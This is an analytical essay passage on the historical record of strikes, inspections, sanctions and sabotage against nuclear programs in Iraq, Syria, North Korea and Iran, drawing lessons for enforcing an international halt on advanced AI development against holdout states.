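Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows its members civilian reactors monitored by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the mid-1970s it asked France for a type of reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 agreed to supply a research reactor, Osirak, that was much worse at making plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, still gave Israel good reason to worry by saying publicly that the purchase was the first actual step toward an Arab atomic weapon.

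Israel tried to stop France from supplying Iraq with a nuclear reactor, first through diplomacy with France and the United States, and then through sabotage. In spring 1979 Israeli agents bombed the reactor core while it was awaiting shipment in a French port, but only damaged it, according to Fields in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*. Israeli agents may also have murdered three engineers who worked for the program. France still delivered the reactor. On 7 June 1981, before it had ever run, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it in under two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

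Prime Minister Menachem Begin defended the raid by saying that "another Holocaust would have happened" without it. His policy of denying such weapons to states that seek Israel's destruction became known as the Begin doctrine (*Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). Few governments accepted his defense at the time. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack on 19 June in Resolution 487, with the United States voting in favor. The resolution entitled Iraq to claim compensation and called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA, but it imposed no sanctions.

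### What the strike did to Iraq's program

Many officials later decided that Israel had been right. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making his job easier, and Bill Clinton called the raid "a really good thing" in retrospect. They argue that Iraq would otherwise have had a bomb by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

Estimates of how much plutonium the Osirak reactor could have made differ widely. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (2005), collected several. The CIA put it at about 1 kg a year, the Iraqis at 2, the French at 4 and the Israelis at 8. Even a very sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kg, so Iraq would have had enough for one after between seven months and five years. These figures all assume that nobody stopped Iraq, but Reiter concludes that it would probably have been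 caught. French technicians worked at the reactor every day, and Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the pool about 1,200 times to make a single weapon. The extra fuel this used would also have alerted France, which could then have cut off the supply.

He also argues that the raid made Saddam more determined. Three months later Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel. By Reiter's figures, the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 and $10 billion. It also became secret. On Jafar's advice Iraq stayed in the treaty, so that inspectors would keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to disperse their factories and hide the heat they gave off.

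Saddam's will explains only part of the growth in those figures. With the reactor gone, Iraq had to enrich uranium, which takes far more people, machinery and money than running a reactor that France had already built.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) uses Iraqi sources that became available after 2003. She finds that the attack set off a secret weapons program that hadn't existed before, and also forced Iraq onto a slower technical path. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Reiter thinks Iraq was already trying before 1981, and reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon. But the report of that order comes from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom several colleagues and a former inspector have accused of exaggerating. On either account, the effort before the raid was small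 and poorly organized.

The analyst Jeremy Tamsett makes the best case for the strike. He argues that Iraq never solved its problems with enrichment, and cites its lack of a bomb in 1991 as proof. Peter Ford, in a 2004 thesis excerpted by History News Network, similarly argues that the raid devastated the program, though he says it also hardened Saddam's desire for a weapon and gave Israel a benefit it could get only once. Reiter answers that Tamsett assumes Osirak could make 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times even the Israeli estimate. Iraq also hadn't finished designing the explosive parts of a bomb by 1991, and would have needed them whether it used plutonium or enriched uranium.

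The raid probably did not stop an Iraqi bomb in 1991, because Iraq would not have had one by then anyway. The war over Kuwait stopped the program. Jafar expected Iraq's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to be ready by 1993 or 1994. The secret program might well have succeeded later in the decade if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, a mistake Israel could not have counted on.

### Why Syria did not rebuild

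In September 2007 Israel bombed another unfinished reactor, at al-Kibar in eastern Syria, which North Korea was helping to build. George W. Bush had refused an Israeli request to bomb the site because he expected "severe blowback" from an attack without warning or a stated justification. Israel gave neither, but it faced very little blowback. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that few leaders condemned Israel. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more, and never rebuilt the reactor.

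Braut-Hegghammer offers one explanation in the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. A state that has barely begun may find it too expensive to start again, and may not find another supplier. A state that is some way along has trained people and powerful officials with a stake in continuing, who can use the attack to argue for doing so. A state that can already make its own bomb material may speed up its work. On this view, Syria was poorly placed to start again because its single reactor depended on North Korea. Iraq's program was drifting in 1981, but the country had enough oil money and scientists, who numbered in the hundreds, to try a different method.

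Secrecy probably mattered too. Iraq had declared Osirak and accepted inspections, so it could present itself as the victim of an attack on a lawful project. Syria had hidden al-Kibar and denied that it was a reactor, so it could not complain much without explaining what Israel had bombed. Israel did not officially acknowledge the strike for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's president to do nothing. Civil war broke out in Syria in 2011, so nobody can say whether the country would eventually have tried again.

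A government planning to strike a holdout's data center would want to know whether the holdout is more like Syria or Iraq. A country that has smuggled in a few thousand chips and hired foreign engineers is closer to Syria, and its project may end if the coalition destroys the chips and can prevent it from buying more. A country with its own researchers and several ways to get hardware is closer to Iraq. After losing one large site, it might turn to many small ones or to better algorithms. It would also have learned that opening a site to inspectors had not protected the site.

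### The wider record of attacks

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compiled every known attack on a nuclear facility since 1941, along with the cases in which a government seriously considered one but held back. To assess whether attacks work, they examined 16 that took place between 1942 and 2007, most of them during wars that had begun for other reasons. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012), which summarizes the results, lists only two peacetime strikes, on Osirak in Iraq and al-Kibar in Syria.

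Both peacetime strikes modestly delayed the target's program, by their assessment. Israel had an advantage because each country had concentrated its work in one place. Wartime attacks were less effective. In 1991 American aircraft bombed Iraq's nuclear sites for weeks, but many of the bombs missed, and several facilities survived because the United States didn't know where they were, or that they existed. Strikes could also help indirectly by scaring off suppliers. France refused to rebuild Osirak, which may have set Iraq back as much as the bombs did.

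The attacks that delayed a nuclear program came well before the target was close to a bomb. A strike is easiest to carry out at that stage, but it is also hardest to justify because the threat is still remote. A coalition enforcing a halt on AI would face the same problem. If it bombed a half-built data center, it could be fairly confident that the strike would work but would have many doubts about its right to attack. If it waited for better evidence, the developers might already have copied the model elsewhere.

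*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, also finds that governments are much more likely to attack when the two states have a history of violent conflict or when the target has an authoritarian government. It finds that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation does not deter states that feel sufficiently threatened. However, India approved plans to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s and then called off the raid, partly because officials feared condemnation. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear program before China's first test in 1964, but decided against it because it thought the military consequences would be too severe.

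A coalition might not strike the most dangerous holdout, because governments have bombed old enemies. A holdout that had never fought a coalition member, or that was a democracy, might reasonably doubt that anyone would attack it, even if its AI project was as reckless as a hostile dictatorship's.

### Disarmament by inspection

Iraq's defeat in Kuwait gave the Security Council powers over the country that no arms-control treaty provides. Resolution 687, adopted in April 1991, required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 km, and never to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held. The IAEA would deal with the nuclear program and a new UN Special Commission with the rest. The embargo in force since August 1990 would continue, but its ban on Iraqi exports, chiefly oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq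 had disarmed.

Iraq lied to inspectors from the start, declaring some chemical weapons and missiles but denying that it had a nuclear weapons program or any biological weapons. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks leaving a military base with calutrons, large electromagnetic devices for enriching uranium. In September another team found documents on bomb design, and Iraqi forces surrounded the team in a car park for four days to stop it from taking the documents away. The size of the nuclear program astonished the inspectors. The IAEA had missed most of it despite visiting Iraq throughout the 1980s, and so had Western intelligence services.

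The inspectors then eliminated parts of Iraq's weapons programs that had survived ten years of strikes. They blew up the main site for designing a bomb and removed the last weapons-usable uranium by early 1994. The Special Commission supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agents and 48 long-range missiles. Iraq admitted to an offensive biological program only in July 1995, and inspectors demolished its main factory the following year.

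Force backed up the inspections. In January 1993, when Iraq obstructed the inspectors, American cruise missiles hit an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah that had survived the Gulf War largely intact. The strike was much better informed than those of 1991, and according to Fuhrmann it significantly curtailed that part of the program. The last attack, a four-day American and British bombing campaign in December 1998, seems to have hit only one facility relevant to the nuclear program. The inspectors had left Iraq shortly before it began, and Iraq did not let them back for almost four years, so the outside world lost its best source of information.

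Iraq also had reason to be suspicious of the inspections. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used them to listen in on Iraqi communications about Saddam's security. Any state that admits inspectors to its data centers will wonder whether they are also gathering other intelligence.

### The embargo and its victims

The embargo was among the harshest in modern history. Iraq depended on oil exports and imported most of its food, and the embargo stopped almost all of its trade except in medicine and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. From December 1996, Iraq could sell oil under UN supervision to buy food and other essentials.

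For years people believed that the embargo had killed half a million children, a figure that comes from a 1999 survey by UNICEF and the Iraqi government. The survey found that, in the parts of Iraq Saddam controlled, deaths of children under five had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in the late 1980s to 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF calculated that about 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. Richard Garfield, a public health researcher at Columbia University, estimated that there were at least 100,000 of these additional deaths by early 1998, and more likely 227,000.

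Surveys after Saddam's fall found no such rise in child deaths. In 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli argued in *BMJ Global Health* that his government had manipulated the 1999 data to turn opinion against the sanctions. Their case is persuasive because several later surveys agree with one another and not with the 1999 survey. The embargo still impoverished millions of Iraqis who had no say in the weapons program, while Saddam's government earned billions of dollars from smuggling and kickbacks. A coalition that imposed sanctions this broad on a holdout should expect accusations of mass killing that it cannot refute for years.

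The embargo did contribute to disarmament, because Saddam wanted it lifted and could hope to achieve that by giving up weapons. But American leaders weakened this incentive. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush said he didn't want to lift the sanctions while Saddam remained in power, and the Clinton administration took a similar position. If a government expects the punishment to continue whatever it does, it has little reason to comply. The members of a halt would have to be ready to restore trade with a former holdout, and even to sell it supervised computing power, even if they detested its leader.

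### The war over weapons that were not there

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program, although the State Department's analysts disagreed about the nuclear part. The Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply in November, and UN inspectors returned. By mid-March they had carried out more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program. The United States and Britain invaded less than two weeks later.

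After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than 1,000 people, searched the country with full access to its sites and could interrogate captured officials. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and destroyed its chemical stockpile, mostly in the same year. It found only some old chemical shells. Saddam had hoped to revive his weapons programs after the sanctions ended, but he had no formal plan. The group also found that the loss of the reactor in 1981 had "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005).

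By 2003 coercion had worked, but the governments that had applied it didn't know it had. More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians had died violently by the time American troops withdrew in 2011, according to the monitoring group Iraq Body Count.

The intelligence agencies had missed a huge program before 1991, and that failure helped cause this one because many analysts were determined not to be fooled twice. Every gap in Iraq's accounts looked like concealment, and there were many gaps because Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records. When it later tried to account for them, it had little evidence beyond rubble and the word of officials who had lied for years. Saddam also preferred to leave some doubt about his weapons because he didn't want Iran to know how weak he was.

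A search that finds nothing can also leave an accuser almost as sure as before. Take an official who in late 2002 was 90% certain that Iraq had hidden weapons, and who gave the inspectors only a 30% chance of finding them by March. After they had found none, the official should still have been

(0.9 × 0.7) / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1) = 86%

certain. Had the official believed that the inspectors would find any weapons 90% of the time, the same result should have cut that certainty to 47%. Iraq could cooperate with inspectors, but it had no control over how much faith Washington put in them.

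A government accused of secretly training a forbidden AI would have even more trouble clearing itself. Laboratories can test the fragments and residues of destroyed chemical shells, but a deleted model leaves nothing to test, and no one can prove that there isn't another copy. The MIRI draft would give the accused five days to explain itself, which Iraq failed to do in twelve years. Chips are easier to account for than models if someone has kept records of them from the factory onward and watched their destruction. A state that scrapped its illegal cluster in private to avoid embarrassment would repeat what Iraq did in the summer of 1991.

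## North Korea: sanctions on a state that could hit back

When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, Iraq had already given up its nuclear program. North Korea restarted its program that winter, tested a bomb in October 2006, and now has dozens of bombs. The Security Council has imposed some of its harshest sanctions on the country, but nobody has attacked its nuclear sites. North Korea is the kind of poor, isolated holdout that advocates of a halt expect to be able to stop.

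### The strike that Clinton considered

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The administration of George H. W. Bush discussed using force. Even Dick Cheney, who had praised the Israeli raid on Osirak, rejected the idea, according to documents from the National Security Archive (2017), a research group at George Washington University.

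The crisis peaked in spring 1994, when North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon. Within months it could have extracted enough plutonium for about six bombs. Defense Secretary William Perry and his aide Ashton Carter drew up a detailed plan to destroy the reactor with precision-guided bombs. They later wrote, in an article quoted in Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea*, that they were "highly confident" they could do this without releasing radioactivity. But they also thought a war would probably follow.

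North Korea had thousands of artillery pieces, many within range of Seoul. According to *The Two Koreas*, a history by the journalist Don Oberdorfer, military leaders told President Clinton to expect 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days of a war. General Gary Luck, the American commander in Korea, thought a full-scale war could kill a million people. American officials believed that they and the South Koreans would "undoubtedly win", according to OODA Loop's *US foresaw a costly victory in war with North Korea — in 1994* (2017). The National Security Archive (2014) reports that South Korea's defense minister told Perry another war would wipe out his country.

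The United States wanted reinforcements in place before any strike, but sending them could also have started a war. North Korean officers had watched the United States build up forces for months before attacking Iraq in 1991. Records from the National Security Archive (2013) show that they warned American officials they would not allow the same thing in Korea.

A successful strike would not have destroyed plutonium that North Korea had already hidden. South Korean officials thought the North had enough for one to three weapons, according to the Heritage Foundation's *North Korea's Nuclear Threat Challenges the World and Tests America's Resolve*.

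### The Agreed Framework and its collapse

In June 1994 former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, where Kim Il Sung agreed to freeze North Korea's nuclear program. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, the country would shut down its plutonium plants and let inspectors watch them. In return it would get fuel oil and two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs.

The freeze halted work on a larger reactor, which the Heritage Foundation expected to make enough plutonium for about six bombs a year, perhaps from 1995. On that schedule it could have produced enough for more than 40 by the end of 2002, but North Korea never finished it. The threat of force may have helped bring about the deal. Perry later said that the United States "really meant it" in 1994 when it said it would not permit a North Korean bomb (Philstar, 2017). But North Korea also got something in exchange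 for stopping, and Washington never convincingly offered Saddam such an exchange.

In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, a second route to a bomb that inspectors at the plutonium plants could not see. The United States and its partners stopped the fuel oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor. Each side blamed the other. The enrichment was a serious breach, but the reactors promised to North Korea were also years behind schedule.

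### Leaving the treaty

On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have jeopardized its supreme interests. The member must explain those events, but it decides for itself whether they justify leaving. North Korea had also given notice in March 1993, but suspended it one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In 2003 it claimed that it owed only the one remaining day of notice.

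The other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid, and the Security Council did not punish it. The treaty doesn't explicitly require a departing state to dismantle what it built as a member. A state can therefore stay in while it trains scientists and builds plants, then leave when it is ready to make weapons.

The MIRI draft's rules on withdrawal are much stricter, but a coalition would still have to enforce them. Almost four years passed between North Korea's withdrawal and its first nuclear test. Other governments spent much of that time on talks, because a strike was still dangerous and China, which supplied much of the North's food and fuel, opposed severe pressure. A coalition would probably have less time to respond to a state that left an AI halt with a large stock of chips.

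### Sanctions since 2006

Five days after the first test, the Security Council passed Resolution 1718, which banned trade with North Korea in major weapons, luxury goods, and materials for its nuclear and missile programs. The Council passed nine more sanctions resolutions by the end of 2017. The early ones focused on the weapons programs. From 2016 the Council targeted the wider economy, banning exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capping oil imports. Over the same eleven years North Korea carried out six nuclear tests and, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, fired more than 120 ballistic missiles.

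The later sanctions hurt North Korea's economy. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's exports fell by 86% in 2018. At a summit in Hanoi the following February, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the Yongbyon nuclear complex if the main sanctions of 2016 and 2017 ended. Donald Trump wanted him to give up more, and the talks failed. The sanctions had given Washington something to trade, but by then Kim already had nuclear weapons and could offer to give up Yongbyon while keeping them.

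North Korea also earns money in ways that trade bans don't reach. It sends computer specialists abroad to work under false identities, and it steals cryptocurrency. Its hackers took at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, including $1.4 billion from a single exchange, Bybit, according to The Star's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025). Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) reports that the American government put the year's total at more than $2 billion.

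Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave North Korea a better customer for its weapons. North Korea has sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles, 9 million shells and rockets, and more than 11,000 troops, and received fuel and weapons in return, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea’s troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*. The two countries signed a mutual defense treaty in June 2024. China's trade with North Korea also returned to its pre-pandemic level in 2025, according to media reports cited in Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

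### The end of the expert panel

From 2009 a UN panel of eight experts investigated breaches of the sanctions. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen members of the Security Council voted for renewal and China abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* records the arguments. Russia called the panel biased and complained that the sanctions had no end date and had failed. The American delegate replied that the panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations. The South Korean delegate compared the veto to destroying a security camera "to avoid being caught red-handed".

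Russia had an obvious interest in ending the panel, but its complaint that the sanctions were open-ended has some merit. The embargo on Iraq had the same weakness.

The sanctions remain in force. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace the panel. It publishes reports, but some Council members appear to feel that it lacks the authority of a UN body, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). At the start of May 2026, the UN committee overseeing the sanctions had no chair because Council members could not agree how to share out such posts.

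*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that North Korea had probably assembled around 60 warheads by January 2026 and had enough material for at least 90. The warhead estimate was 10 higher than a year earlier. It is uncertain because the IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009 and relies on satellite images and public information. In November 2026 the agency reported that North Korea had completed the exterior of another extension to an enrichment plant at Yongbyon (*North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility*, The Straits Times, 2026).

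### How often sanctions work

The best-known study of sanctions, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, covered 115 cases from 1914 to 1990 and counted 40 successes, or about a third. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape accepted only 5 of the 40, which lowered the success rate to about 4% of all cases. He argued that force had settled 18 of the others, that the target had made no clear concession in 8, that 6 were not economic sanctions, and that 3 were indeterminate.

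The two counts differ mainly because they measure different things. Hufbauer's team counts sanctions as a success if they contributed substantially to an outcome that met at least part of their aim, even if military force contributed too. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions work by themselves. Hufbauer's count is more relevant to a coalition willing to use force, since such a coalition would apply several kinds of pressure at once. If the coalition hopes that sanctions will spare it from using force, Pape's discouraging count is more relevant.

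Hufbauer's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, which gives a later count, reports that sanctions still succeeded about a third of the time in 224 episodes up to 2014. But they succeeded less often in cases like North Korea's, with a rate of 18% when the two sides were already hostile and 27% against autocracies. Since 1970, sanctions with ambitious goals, such as weakening a country's military, succeeded in 15 of 53 episodes. These rates aren't the odds in a new dispute, partly because a threat that works at once may never be recorded as a sanction. Hufbauer notes that threats alone persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to stop pursuing nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Both relied on the United States for protection, so they had much more to lose than North Korea did.

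Sanctions are also slow. The successful episodes lasted 4.4 years on average, and the failures lasted 8.5. Hufbauer recommends imposing the harshest measures at the start, because gradual pressure gives a government time to adapt and rally its people. The Security Council instead increased pressure on North Korea gradually, waiting ten years to target its main exports.

### What an AI holdout would lose

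Sanctions on an AI holdout would matter most if they cut off chips, chipmaking equipment and skilled people. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining export controls with caps on chip production and a global registry that tracks chips from factory to user.

In one respect, sanctions on an AI holdout should work better than those on North Korea, which mines its own uranium and based its first plutonium reactor on a published British design. No country can make the most advanced AI chips by itself. A holdout with some chipmaking machines could run them for a while but would eventually need spare parts and foreign engineers. Cutting off skilled people would be harder. A coalition could bar its citizens from working for the holdout and refuse to train the holdout's students, but it could not take away what researchers there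 already knew.

The main weakness of a cutoff is that it stops only new supplies, so a state can keep using the chips it already has. A state might own 20,000 H100s on the day a coalition stops selling to it. At 2025 prices, those chips would have cost about $625 million, less than a third of what North Korea stole in cryptocurrency that year by the American count. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, they could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations a day. They would pass the draft's ban threshold in 14 hours, match the compute used to train Kimi K2.5 in three and a half days, and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months.

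Its effect comes later. Suppose 10% of the chips fail each year, and the state had planned to buy another 20,000 annually.

| Years after the cutoff | Chips with the cutoff | Chips without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 18,000 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 16,200 | 54,200 |
| 3 | 14,580 | 68,780 |

After three years the state has about a fifth of the chips it would otherwise have had, but still nearly three quarters of those it started with. The failure rate is a guess, and a higher one would help the coalition. If the state's training methods improved by just over 11% a year, that would make up for the failures. If they kept improving threefold each year, the 14,580 remaining chips could do the work of almost 400,000 chips using today's methods. A holdout whose researchers were cut off from the rest of the world would probably improve its methods much more slowly, which is a good reason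 to include skilled people in the sanctions.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also want chips to require a regularly renewed license, but that would not affect ordinary chips the holdout already owned. The coalition would need the holdout to agree to surrender those chips, or would have to resort to sabotage or force.

### Retaliation and protection

In the nuclear cases so far, coercion was weakest where the target could retaliate and a great power protected it. North Korea had both advantages. Its threat to Seoul is the main reason Clinton did not bomb Yongbyon in 1994, when the North had at most one or two bombs. Chinese trade, and later Russian purchases and the Russian veto, are much of the reason the sanctions leaked.

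North Korea is only one case, and protection explains only part of it. China and Russia voted for all ten sanctions resolutions, and China enforced the last of them fairly strictly for a time, but North Korea kept its weapons. Its government was also willing to let its people bear hardships that many other governments would not risk. Its ability to retaliate did not make it immune to pressure, since it froze its plutonium program for eight years in exchange for aid.

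An AI holdout might find it harder to get the same protection. If the United States and China both belonged to the coalition, Russia could still veto UN sanctions and promise to defend the holdout. But Russia doesn't make advanced AI chips and would have trouble replacing the lost supply, so the coalition could maintain a chip embargo without its help. Bombing the holdout would risk a war with Russia if Russia had promised to defend it.

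## Stuxnet and covert sabotage

A coalition might prefer sabotage to bombing if a holdout has a powerful protector. The best-documented case is Stuxnet, malicious software that broke centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted it. According to Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), no earlier computer attack is known to have caused physical damage across international borders. *Superintelligence Strategy* likens the covert sabotage it expects under MAIM to Stuxnet.

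### What happened at Natanz

Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Iran connected its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades, and by November 2009 it had installed 8,692 of them at Natanz. Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' speed in ways that could break them, and hid this from the operators. An earlier version was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013).

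Neither side has published a full account, so outsiders rely on the quarterly reports of IAEA inspectors. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) estimates from these reports that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of the plant's total, in late 2009 or early 2010. Up to 10% of the centrifuges failed in an ordinary year, so the attack did roughly a year's worth of normal breakage in a few months.

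The plant nevertheless made significantly more low-enriched uranium between November 2009 and February 2010 than before, and it kept up the higher rate for months afterward. Inspectors found that the number of cascades enriching uranium fell from 28 in August 2009 to 24 in November and 23 at the end of January. Iran disconnected 11 cascades between November and the end of January, but this probably had little effect on output because almost all of them had apparently been spinning empty.

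But the plant performed badly, producing far less than its designers intended and using more raw uranium for each kilogram of product. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) reported that the plant was making about 150 kg a month by 2011, but needed disproportionately more centrifuges to do so. Stuxnet may not explain all of this, because poor manufacturing could have had similar effects. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the broken machines, but they couldn't confirm that Natanz used the equipment Stuxnet was designed to target.

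### How much time it bought

American officials claimed that Stuxnet had set Iran's nuclear program back by 18 months to two years, according to the Inquiries Journal essay *Stuxnet*. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University puts the delay at less than three months in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Belfer Center, 2017). *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence of any serious damage circumstantial and inconclusive. Barzashka thinks the attack may even have helped Iran, partly because it exposed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, according to *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (Physics Today, 2013).

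A rough calculation favors the lower estimates. If Iran lost 1,000 of its 8,692 machines for six months, it lost

6 × (1,000 / 8,692) = 0.7 months

of the plant's full capacity. A delay of 18 months is plausible only if Stuxnet also kept Iran from expanding. It may have done so to some extent. An analysis from February 2011, quoted by the Iran Times, found that Stuxnet had helped slow the plant's growth in 2010, although it had not delayed the buildup of enriched uranium. The same analysis estimated that Iran might have the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in total. Since Iran had already installed 9,000 and broken another 1,000 in routine use, losing 1,000 more would have cost it between a fifth and a half of what it could still build.

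The shortage did not slow Iran for long. Its stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, according to the Cato Institute.

The value of a delay depends on what other governments do with it. Barzashka called the attack ill-timed because Iran was not about to make a weapon. She argued, in a passage quoted by Firstpost, that if Iran had begun producing weapons-grade uranium, a cyberattack could have provided valuable time to deal with the threat in other ways. A coalition enforcing an AI halt could make good use of three months if a dangerous training run was near its end and inspectors were negotiating for access, but so short a delay would matter little against a program that will last for years. A coalition that saves its best cyberattack for a crisis risks losing it, since the holdout might replace its equipment or fix the weakness before then.

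### What it cost the attackers

On Lindsay's account, Stuxnet was a modest result achieved by a rich state with a long head start against a careless target. Many officials drew nearly the opposite conclusion when it became public, taking it as proof that the internet favors attackers and helps weak states hurt strong ones. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, a 2014 exchange with the political scientist Lucas Kello, Lindsay notes that the Bush administration reportedly authorized $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear program, a figure that excludes the expertise and infrastructure American and Israeli intelligence agencies already had. The attackers also spent years on planning and reconnaissance, while Iran had neglected simple precautions such as changing default passwords.

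Slayton agrees that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. Most of the money went on intelligence and skilled labor. Breaking into a computer network can be cheap, but damaging a machine takes detailed knowledge of how it works, and engineers pass much of that knowledge to one another without writing it down. The attackers probably needed spies on the ground to get it.

The cost of sabotage matters less than what it achieves. Slayton points out that both sides valued Iran's nuclear program far more than anything they spent on attacking or defending it. A coalition that believed the AI in a data center might kill everyone would readily spend $300 million on sabotage, but it would care very much if the resulting delay were only three months.

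Stuxnet may also look less effective when judged alone. Lindsay now sees it as part of two decades of secret campaigns, according to the Hertie School. Foreign agents reportedly also tampered with power units that Iran had bought in Turkey. Albright and colleagues thought that disrupting Iran's smuggling networks had slowed the program significantly and harmed few bystanders. A coalition that planned only a single cyberattack would be copying just part of the campaign.

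### Why states still choose sabotage

Because nobody admitted the attack, Iran's leaders could play it down. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said the software had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges", and the head of Iran's nuclear agency claimed that his staff had stopped it before it did any harm. Neither could have said this after an airstrike. Stuxnet also isn't known to have killed anyone, whereas the raid on Osirak killed eleven people. These advantages matter most against a state that can hit back hard. Lindsay argues that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is working, because the attacker is too worried about retaliation to use anything stronger.

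The wider campaign against Iran did kill people, however. In November 2010 a bomb in Tehran killed Majid Shahriari, a nuclear scientist, and Iran blamed Israel and the United States.

Iran responded in a similarly deniable way. General William Shelton, then head of the US Air Force Space Command, said in January 2013 that Iran had stepped up its cyber efforts after the attack on Natanz. In August 2012, attackers had wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and American officials blamed Iran. Stuxnet can't be the only reason Iran built up its cyber forces, but it gave Iran a motive and an example.

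The attackers also lost control of Stuxnet, which spread well beyond Natanz although it was designed to damage only a narrow set of equipment. A security company in Belarus found it in mid-2010, and experts around the world then analyzed it and published their findings. Lindsay notes that Iran got the resulting advice and software fixes for free. Albright and colleagues worried that a hostile country might adapt the code to attack American power grids.

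Secrecy also makes sabotage a poor deterrent. Lindsay argues that most cyberweapons are useless for making threats, because a state that learns which flaw an attacker plans to exploit can repair it. A coalition could therefore secretly ruin one holdout's project without discouraging the next. Once Stuxnet became public, it showed other governments what its makers could do, but the makers could no longer use it in the same form.

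### A data center compared with a centrifuge plant

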